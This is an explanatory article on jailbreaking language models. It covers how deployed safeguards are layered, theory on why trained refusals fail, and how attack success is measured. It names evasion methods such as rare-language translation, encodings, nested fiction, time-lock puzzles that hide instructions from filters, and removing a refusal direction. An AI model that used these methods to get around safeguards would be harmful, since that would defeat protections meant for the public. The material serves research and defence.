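# Jailbreaking generative AI models: theory, experiments, audits and recorded misuse

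## What a jailbreak is and which safeguards it has to get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a generative AI model to produce content that its safeguards are meant to block. Generative models produce new text, code, pictures or sound in response to a prompt, which is a request and any material supplied with it. They are used in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, coding assistants and image generators. Developers safeguard these models by training them to decline some requests and by adding further checks around them. Users have looked for ways around both since chatbots became popular in late 2022.

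### What a model does with a prompt

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, estimating which token is likely to come next from those before it. It learns to do this in pre-training, when its developer trains it to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) describes the stages that usually follow. Developers first train the model further on a smaller collection of good answers. Then people compare candidate answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, is part of these later stages.

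The order matters. Pre-training yields wanted and unwanted abilities from the same text: a model that can help a student debug a program has most of what it needs to help someone write a virus. Later training makes the unwanted answers less likely, but the underlying ability can remain, and an attacker can try to bring it back out. (Why trained refusals give way is a question of theory with its own literature.)

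Developers restrict answers because of what a small number of users might do with them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the kinds of harm the company weighs when writing its usage policy: physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to individual autonomy. The most extreme worry is that a model could coach someone with only a basic scientific education through developing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that they lacked the skill to develop alone. Most restricted subjects are less clear-cut. In computer security, the standard example, defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software, so a rule that stops every attacker will also stop many defenders.

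### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user pastes a program into a coding assistant that a company has built on a rented model, and asks for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw in the program to break in. The user might be a criminal or a penetration tester, whose job is to attack a client's systems with the client's permission. Anthropic therefore classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and aims to block it in Claude Fable 5, a model it released for general use in June 2026, while letting the same user repair a flaw that someone has already identified.

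The software places a system prompt before the user's message. In it, the developer or the company behind the application sets out what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The system prompt is written in advance, so it takes no account of the particular request. It also has no separate means of enforcement, because it is only text at the start of the channel through which, as NIST points out, a language model receives both instructions and data. A company that wants a firmer limit can restrict what its users may enter. Anthropic suggests that its business customers consider a fixed set of prompts or a single body of documents.

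The next safeguard is the model's own trained refusal. The model can use everything in its context: the system prompt, the conversation so far, the pasted program, and any documents or web pages that the software has fetched. This is enough to distinguish a question about a famous old virus from a request for a new one, but the model cannot check who is asking, even if the user claims to be a penetration tester. Some developers now give the model a little more information about the user. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to refuse a broader range of borderline requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

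Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model and usually smaller, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier that checks answers can block a harmful one even if the prompt looked innocent and the model complied. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens without adding much cost or delay, which limits how large and thorough they can be.

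Instead of reading text, some newer classifiers examine a model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes while composing an answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions these "activation classifiers", which the company introduced with the earlier GPT-5.6 models. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the system pauses the answer when it detects a suspicious pattern in the activations, and a separate check determines whether the answer can continue.

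Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) and sometimes miss harmful ones, so the developer has to choose which error to prefer. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set that model's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" wider than in any earlier launch, which leads to more false positives. If the classifiers catch the exploit request in the example, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

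If these safeguards miss an exchange, developers may still find it later, because they also examine stored traffic. This offline monitoring cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can use slower, stronger classifiers and examine many conversations together. Anthropic uses software that summarizes individual exchanges, then checks the summaries together for misuse at the account level. An automated propaganda campaign, for instance, might consist of hundreds of posts that look unremarkable individually. If the company finds misuse, it can warn the account holder, close the account or retrain its classifiers.

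This kind of monitoring requires keeping data, which is the reason Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives for holding customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days. Monitoring is also limited in the case followed here, because the user reached the model through another company's application, over an API (a connection that lets one program call another). Anthropic can tell that company's users apart only if the company chooses to pass on an identifier for each.

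In the remaining layer, the developer decides who may use which model before any requests are made. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic initially gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI likewise planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers before widening access for defenders. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the vetting for an earlier model, in which staff check by hand whether an organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how well it protects its own systems. Unlike the other layers, this vetting lets the developer distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal, but it takes place before the developer can see what an approved user will request.

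Stacking safeguards like this is usually called defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a way to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails. An illustration from the next edition, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, shows slices of Swiss cheese, where a solid part of one slice covers a hole in another. Testing is needed to find out how well the safeguards cover each other's gaps in practice. Most public detail about them comes from the companies that operate them, and Anthropic redacted its 2025 safeguards report partly to keep useful information from attackers.

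### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user. On this wording the intention is enough, and an attempt that fails is still a jailbreak. Researchers who want to count successes need something stricter. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", begins with a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that a safety-trained model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to get a new prompt, and the model responds to that:

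$$P_j = T(P_{harm}), \qquad R = M(P_j)$$

The jailbreak succeeds if $Judge(R, P_{harm})$ is true, meaning that a judge (a person or another model) finds that the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge doesn't see the transformed prompt, because the rewording may have hidden what the attacker wanted. An answer that sounds cooperative but contains nothing useful should therefore count as a failure. Some judges may still count it as a success, so every reported success rate depends on the judge's standards.

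The formula treats the target as a single model, but a product adds other components around the model, and people disagree about whether a jailbreak has to beat the model or the whole product. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a security researcher announced that they had broken its safety controls through prompting. Anthropic replied that the technique had not bypassed the safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Both statements could be true, since a prompt can overcome a trained refusal without producing anything the classifiers are meant to stop. The full system is the better unit for judging danger to the public, because that is what an attacker faces. A test on the model alone is informative about refusal training but much less informative about the product.

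The press often also uses "jailbreaking" to mean getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt. NIST treats this as a separate attack, called prompt extraction. Anthropic does not try to prevent it because the company publishes its system prompts.

### Prompt injection, altered models and stolen access

Most security engineers now use "prompt injection" to mean hiding instructions in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains text directing it to send the user's private data elsewhere. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the developer's restrictions.

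The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces.

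Sources do not use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" consistently. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) classes jailbreaks as one category of prompt injection. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's own instructions compete with the system prompt, and "indirect prompt injection" for cases where the instructions are planted in outside material. Jailbreaks are still worth separating from indirect prompt injection, because a model that resists one may not resist the other. OpenAI reports the two separately for Astra.

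Altering an open-weight model requires no clever prompt. Its developer lets anyone download its parameters, the numbers set in training, and anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. Once the model runs on someone else's computer, the developer's classifiers, account reviews and access rules no longer apply to it.

Stolen access also makes a jailbreak unnecessary, because a thief with the API key of an organisation that Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers can ask for blocked material directly. The company's 2025 safeguards report treats abuse of trusted users' exemptions and theft of the model's parameters as threats distinct from publicly available jailbreaks. It also describes paying outside firms to watch for markets in leaked keys. News that criminals used a model in an attack therefore does not show that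 they jailbroke it.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, so the user in the example might obtain an exploit for one type of flaw and then be refused at the next step. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only behaviours within its safety margin that it already considered probably harmless. The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks became a public issue in June 2026, when a US government order over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

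A jailbreak's breadth matters most where harm takes many steps. In its work on weapons, Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which obtain detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. The definition includes detail because a technique can get the model to answer every question and still make the answers worse. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower against threats that require only a little guidance. For those threats, a narrow jailbreak that yields the right answer would be enough.

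NIST uses "universal" in a related sense, for an attack that works across many separate queries. It calls an attack "transferable" if it also works on models other than the one it was found on. An attack can have either property without the other.

### Where the word comes from

The term "jailbreak" is older than chatbots and may have begun with tools for breaking out of a "jail" on Unix-like computers, which confines a program or user to one part of the file system. It took its modern meaning from iPhone owners who removed Apple's restrictions to install software the company had not approved. Owners of games consoles did the same to run home-made games, and in 2011 Sony sued the programmer George Hotz and others over a jailbreak of the PlayStation 3. Manufacturers closed holes with updates and hobbyists looked for new ones, a pattern that has carried over to AI. Unlike jailbreaking a phone,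 jailbreaking a model with a prompt doesn't change the model, so other users still face the same safeguards.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 the press was writing about "jailbreaks" for it. Users traded prompts on public forums and chat servers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites earlier research that sorted the prompts circulating on platforms such as Reddit and Discord into 131 "jailbreak communities". In 2025 Anthropic was offering between $1,500 and $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak that defeated its weapons classifiers.

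### What the evidence consists of

Theoretical work and experiments on models' inner workings address why a trained refusal can fail. Laboratory tests of jailbreak prompts measure how often refusals fail for a given model, set of requests and judge. Tests of defences use much the same method to measure what a safeguard stops and how many harmless requests it blocks. Prompts gathered from forums are evidence of what people outside laboratories write and share, though a prompt's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

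Audits and red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses) can show whether a product in public use resists jailbreaks with its layers of safeguards in place. Reports of cyberattacks help show whether criminals have used jailbreaks and how much uplift they got, meaning what the model let them do beyond what other available tools already allowed. The records of the Fable 5 suspension concern how serious a jailbreak has to be before a company or government should act. Results from chatbots cannot show whether similar methods could steer people's mental states, which would have to be tested in experiments on people.

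## Theory of why trained refusals can fail

Most explanations of jailbreaks start from two observations about refusal training: it comes after pre-training, and it seems to change the model little. Some theorists have instead proved that certain kinds of safeguard cannot be perfect, however well a company builds them.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

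One proposed explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. The conflict is partly built into the training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, with one penalty for drifting too far from the pre-trained model and another for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. So even during safety training, part of the objective pulled the model back towards the pre-trained one, which did not refuse.

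The other proposed cause is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle. A model can learn an obscure notation from internet text and follow instructions written in it, although its safety training never included a refusal in that notation. The model may then answer a harmful request in that notation as it would have before safety training.

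To test the idea of competing objectives, Wei and colleagues wrote prompts meant to make a model's objectives conflict, then altered the part meant to cause the conflict. The altered prompts lost most or all of their effect on GPT-4. The most telling evidence for mismatched generalisation was that GPT-4 understood requests in a particular encoding and answered some of the harmful ones, while the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4 had this weakness because it had an extra ability that needed safeguards.

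"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that larger models probably won't stop trained refusals from failing. It calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model itself, because a filter can't flag a request written in a cipher that the model understands but the filter can't read.

The two causes are still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models, so they could only confirm it indirectly, and the categories are broad enough that almost any successful jailbreak will fit one of them after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for these failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports attacks that fit mismatched generalisation. The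 distinction is still useful in practice, because more varied safety training should narrow a gap in coverage but won't remove a conflict between goals.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the place in an answer where refusal training has its effect. They compared versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, from before and after that training. For 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, they measured how far the two versions disagreed about the next token at each position $k$:

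$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{base}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. The quantity, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterward. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would have.

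In the reverse experiment, models without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, those rates fell to as low as 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned in pre-training that text beginning as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could succeed by changing only the opening.

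The usual training rarely teaches a model to stop a harmful answer partway through. People who write example answers hardly ever begin a harmful one and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it generates itself. Once those reliably open with a refusal, training almost never reaches a harmful answer already begun. The model is therefore unlikely to refuse once an attacker has got it past the opening.

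Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this account into a theorem. They suppose that after some position $t_c$ the untrained model gives the next token of a training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. At the start of safety training, the effect of the model's parameters $\theta$ on its later predictions is then small:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\|_F < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad (t>t_c)$$

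The constant $C$ limits how strongly the parameters can move the model's raw scores for each token. If the model gives each later token a probability of 0.99, the bound is about $0.14\,C$, and nearly all the learning happens at the opening. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5, which Lyu and colleagues call a soft version of their assumption. At 0.5 the bound is $C$, which is no reduction, so the theorem describes an idealised form of the mechanism and doesn't yet account for the size of the effect in these models.

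Lyu and colleagues also found that harmful text can derail a refusal well after it has begun, so protecting a longer part of the answer is only a partial remedy. They want models to learn to recover from any point in an answer.

Safety training can reach further into an answer than it usually does. Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and the resulting model resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changed the order of the training material. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it answers or refuses, and most of the change from safety training then falls in that assessment.

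It is less certain how common shallow training is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that the supporting evidence covers only selected models and settings. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on a closed commercial model because they would need access to the versions from before and after refusal training.

### A simple feature inside the model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal in the chat models studied depended on one "direction", a fixed pattern of change across a model's activations. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

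A chatbot user cannot edit the model's activations, so this is not itself a jailbreak in the sense used here, but it suggests why jailbreaks are possible. If refusal depends on one simple signal, a prompt may only have to weaken that signal, leaving the model's other abilities intact. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites later studies that traced safety behaviour to small sets of components, and in one case to a single neuron.

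Refusal now seems to involve more than one direction in a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability, and found distinct directions for them. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core with additions particular to each category.

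*Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful, but the refusal disappeared. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that the internal sign of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although it is easy to detect only at special tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

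These results help distinguish the two proposed causes. If the sign of harm is present and the model complies anyway, safety training generalised well enough for the model to recognise the request as harmful, but something else outweighed the refusal. If the sign is missing, mismatched generalisation is the better explanation. Detectors that read a model's internal activity can help only when the sign is still present.

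### The mixture theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training that makes bad behaviour rare can make a model safe. They treat the model's probability distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

A prompt $s$ changes the weights. If the prompt is text that the ill-behaved part would be much more likely to produce, that part counts for more in what follows. By Bayes' rule, the new log-odds of the ill-behaved part are

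$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence typical of $P_-$ adds at least $\beta$ to the log-odds on average, so after $n$ such sentences the log-odds are about $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\beta n$.

If $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=1$, the odds of the ill-behaved part start at 1 to 999, a log-odds of about $-6.9$, and every sentence multiplies them by $e$, or about 2.7. Seven sentences bring the two parts to roughly even odds, and 12 give the ill-behaved part more than 99% of the weight. If better training cut $\alpha$ a thousandfold, to one in a million, even odds would take 14 sentences instead of seven, because the number of sentences needed grows only logarithmically as $\alpha$ shrinks.

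The theorem itself concerns behaviour, scored from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good). Let $\gamma$ be a negative score that the ill-behaved part never exceeds on average. For any small $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and its length need be no more than

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. Further theorems, some of which need extra assumptions, cover common precautions. A protective system prompt raises the guaranteed length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user has to supply more text to overcome them. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$ sentences.

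How much of this applies to real models depends on the theorem's assumptions. Any distribution can be split into two parts, so assuming a mixture is a weak condition. The stronger assumptions are that the ill-behaved part stays bad after every possible prompt, and that $\beta$ doesn't shrink as the prompt grows. If the first sentence in the example added 1 to the log-odds, the next a half, the next a quarter and so on, the total gain would never reach 2, and the ill-behaved part would stay below 1% of the mixture however long the prompt became. The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, and it applies to a model with fixed parameters and no filter around it.

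Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using traits such as agreeableness. They could not extract a real $P_-$, so they substituted a copy of the model fine-tuned to display the bad side of the trait. Across their experiments, they estimated $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ at 18 to 30, which puts the weight of the ill-behaved part between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. But they estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20, far higher than in the example above. In the main experiment, the estimates implied that a prompt of about three sentences would make the model misbehave, which was close to the length it took.

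That is decent evidence for the dynamics but weaker evidence for the mixture, since a fine-tuned copy isn't a component of the original model. The tests also scored only the next sentence, and making a model sound disagreeable for one sentence is very different from getting correct technical help from it over many steps.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in a model without safety training. They conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. The deeper training described earlier might counteract this. If a model learns to refuse even after a run of harmful text, that text is weaker evidence for the ill-behaved part, so $\beta$ falls.

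*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) derives a limit with a different argument. It treats inputs as points in a continuous space and the model's response as a smooth function (strictly, a real-analytic one). The exact values of such a function on one small region determine its values everywhere connected to that region. So if the ideal responses to harmful and harmless inputs follow different formulas, no single model can match both exactly. The proof doesn't rule out a model that comes very close to both.

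### Why a filter cannot be complete

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no safety classifier or other filter can judge every text correctly by its meaning.

The argument starts from the fact that models write programs. Rice's theorem (1953) establishes that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and do something harmful only if the calculation finishes. A filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes in order to classify the program, and no general method for that exists.

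*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the most precise version of the argument. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given string. The proof uses a perfect filter to build such an algorithm, which searches through prompts and the model's random choices until some combination produces the given string, then runs the filter on the result. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

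"Infinitely many" overstates the practical problem, because real answers have a maximum length. The forbidden ones therefore form a finite set, and a perfect filter exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. Glukhov and colleagues had already conceded that the undecidability result doesn't strictly apply to real computers. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. This filter stores correct verdicts for a finite list of likely outputs and blocks everything else. The "infinitely many" theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but it doesn't show that filters work badly.

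*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, models that take actions such as running code. It concludes that a guardrail examining programs before they run cannot catch every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can still enforce some policies exactly, if the developer can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop each action as it comes up. This is little help when the harm lies in the text itself, as with weapons instructions.

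Glukhov and colleagues offered another argument that does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose a model can disguise its answer in any way the user can reverse. Any innocent-looking output could then stand for a forbidden one, and a filter that reads only outputs would have to block everything or nothing. The argument assumes the model can carry out arbitrary transformations without mistakes, and it doesn't cover filters that read the prompt as well as the answer.

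Harmless answers can also be combined into something harmful. Someone might ask for several ordinary pieces of software in separate conversations and assemble them into malware, and a filter that judges each answer separately would have no reason to block any of them. Glukhov and colleagues note that the user has to know which parts to request and how to fit them together. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any forbidden text from single letters supplied by a model, but would learn nothing from the model.

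Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the user learns. If $p$ is the user's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand, and $p'$ is their confidence after talking to the model, the leakage is

$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}$$

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the user still has almost no idea of the answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a safeguard which keeps leakage below a fixed limit must also make the model less useful to honest users, since the same facts serve honest and malicious users. Strictly, none of this is jailbreaking, because the user receives only answers that the safeguards allow, so even a model that nobody could jailbreak would have the problem.

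### Filters that compute less than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter can fail when it computes less than the model it protects.

Ball and colleagues' proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for quickly sealing a message so that opening it requires a set amount of computation. A filter that cannot run long enough to open a harmful instruction sealed this way cannot distinguish it from an ordinary prompt, while a model with more time can open it. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist.

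Ball and colleagues give two objections to using a stronger filter: a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be aligned, and a developer who had one could use it in place of the model. They also prove a result about filters that read the model's answers. It holds even if the filter computes for longer than the model, but it assumes that harmfulness is defined by a standard that neither the filter nor the model can consult.

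An obvious objection to the proof is that nobody would build the model it describes. Ball and colleagues accept that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a fair reason to distrust claims of complete protection, but it does not show that current chatbots have this weakness. The proof also assumes an untrusted model, whereas one with working refusal training could solve the puzzle and still decline the harmful request inside.

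The theorem covers only filters that lack access to the model's internals. A classifier that reads the model's activations can use computation the model has already done, so the proof does not apply to it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from external filters alone, which is close to what Wei and colleagues argued from experiments. Both arguments give developers reason to worry most about abilities that the model has but its filter lacks.

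### The cost of finding a jailbreak

A proof that a jailbreak exists does not show how hard it is to find. Wolf and colleagues' bound counts the sentences in a finished prompt, but not the skill needed to find it or the failed attempts and closed accounts that may come first. Their proof includes a way to generate the prompt, but it requires sampling sentences from $P_-$, which an attacker doesn't have. They report that a fine-tuned stand-in for $P_-$ worked almost as well as the theory predicts, so the search may be practical. However, they showed this for personality traits on an open-weight model with no classifiers around it.

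Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that harmful prompts can be produced with little computation, but only for a model designed to follow them.

Amer and colleagues identify three quantities a developer would need to know: an attacker's share $q$ of all uses, the probability $\sigma$ that the attacker obtains a forbidden answer, and the minimum loss $\lambda$ from each success. The expected loss per use is at least $q\sigma\lambda$, however accurate the filter is for everyone else. An imperfect safeguard that cuts $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.005 lowers this minimum a hundredfold. Developers can only estimate $\sigma$ by attacking particular systems, because no theorem gives its value.

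## Laboratory tests of jailbreak prompts, and how their success is counted

Researchers estimate how often an attack works by applying a jailbreak to each request in a set of harmful requests, sending the resulting prompts to a model and having a judge score the answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get an answer the judge counts as harmful. Published rates for similar attacks range from almost 0% to almost 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers measure success.

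Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight published attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to one judge and 2.7% according to another. They write the success rate as

$$ASR_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\big]$$

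Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ harmful requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on try $t$, $K$ is the number of tries allowed, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful answer. A request counts only once, even if several of its answers are harmful. The researchers choose the requests, the number of tries and the judge, and each choice can change the success rate even when the attack stays the same.

### The harmful requests

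Many early tests used AdvBench, a set of 520 requests written by a language model. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of them asked for bomb-making instructions, so a model's handling of that one topic had an outsized effect on its score. Other sets had different faults. One asked whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Another asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which should not be in any model's training data. A third asked about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 answered without a jailbreak.

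Souly and colleagues replaced these with 313 questions in six categories of content that every major developer prohibited at the time. They checked that leading models refused each question. They also checked that each question had a factual answer, so that a judge could tell a good answer from a confident but bad one.

### The judge

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. This judge gave translation a success rate of 96.0%. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers from the model Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

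Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating prompts into Scots Gaelic, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then had five people rate 1,361 answers from several models and compared the ratings with those of nine automated judges. One of these judges, which searched for refusal phrases, overrated answers by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1.

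Their own judge, StrongREJECT, overrated them by 0.012. It uses a language model to decide whether the answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero. An answer that sounds authoritative (0.75) but gives few particulars (0.25) scores 0.5, just short of success under Nguyen and colleagues' threshold. They got the 2.7% figure for translation with this kind of judge, but they ran it with a different language model and did not check that version against human ratings.

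Judges can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. Its success rate for translation was 62.7%, far above the StrongREJECT-style judge's, but its rate for an attack based on nested fiction was 0%, compared with 37.3% from the StrongREJECT-style judge. The two judges may be sensitive to different writing styles or be based on different definitions of success.

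Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six widely used judges on two collections of answers that people had labelled. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first collection and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT was next, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The developers of JADES also built the first collection, which may have favoured JADES, but JADES led on the second as well.

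A high rate of agreement with human labels can make a judge look better than it is. In the second collection, people had labelled only 73 of 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another test suite, agreed on 85.5%. Mu's percentages imply that it counted 30 answers as successes that people had labelled failures, and missed 18 that people had labelled successes. Because these mistakes partly cancelled out, it would have reported a success rate of 26%, fairly close to the 22% from the human labels. The mistakes might not cancel out for an attack that mostly produces plausible nonsense.

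Automated judges that use more tokens can measure jailbreak success more accurately. In tests on 300 questions labelled by experts, *SoK* found that a panel of several AI models came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate based on human labels. LlamaGuard, a single classifier, was off by 8.33 points but used about one-eighteenth as many tokens. Human labels have limits too, since most people cannot tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

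### A 2% chance, tried 100 times

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may be refused once and answered the next time. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If a jailbreak prompt has a 2% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in 100 tries is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A test that allows one try would give a success rate of 2% for the same prompt and model.

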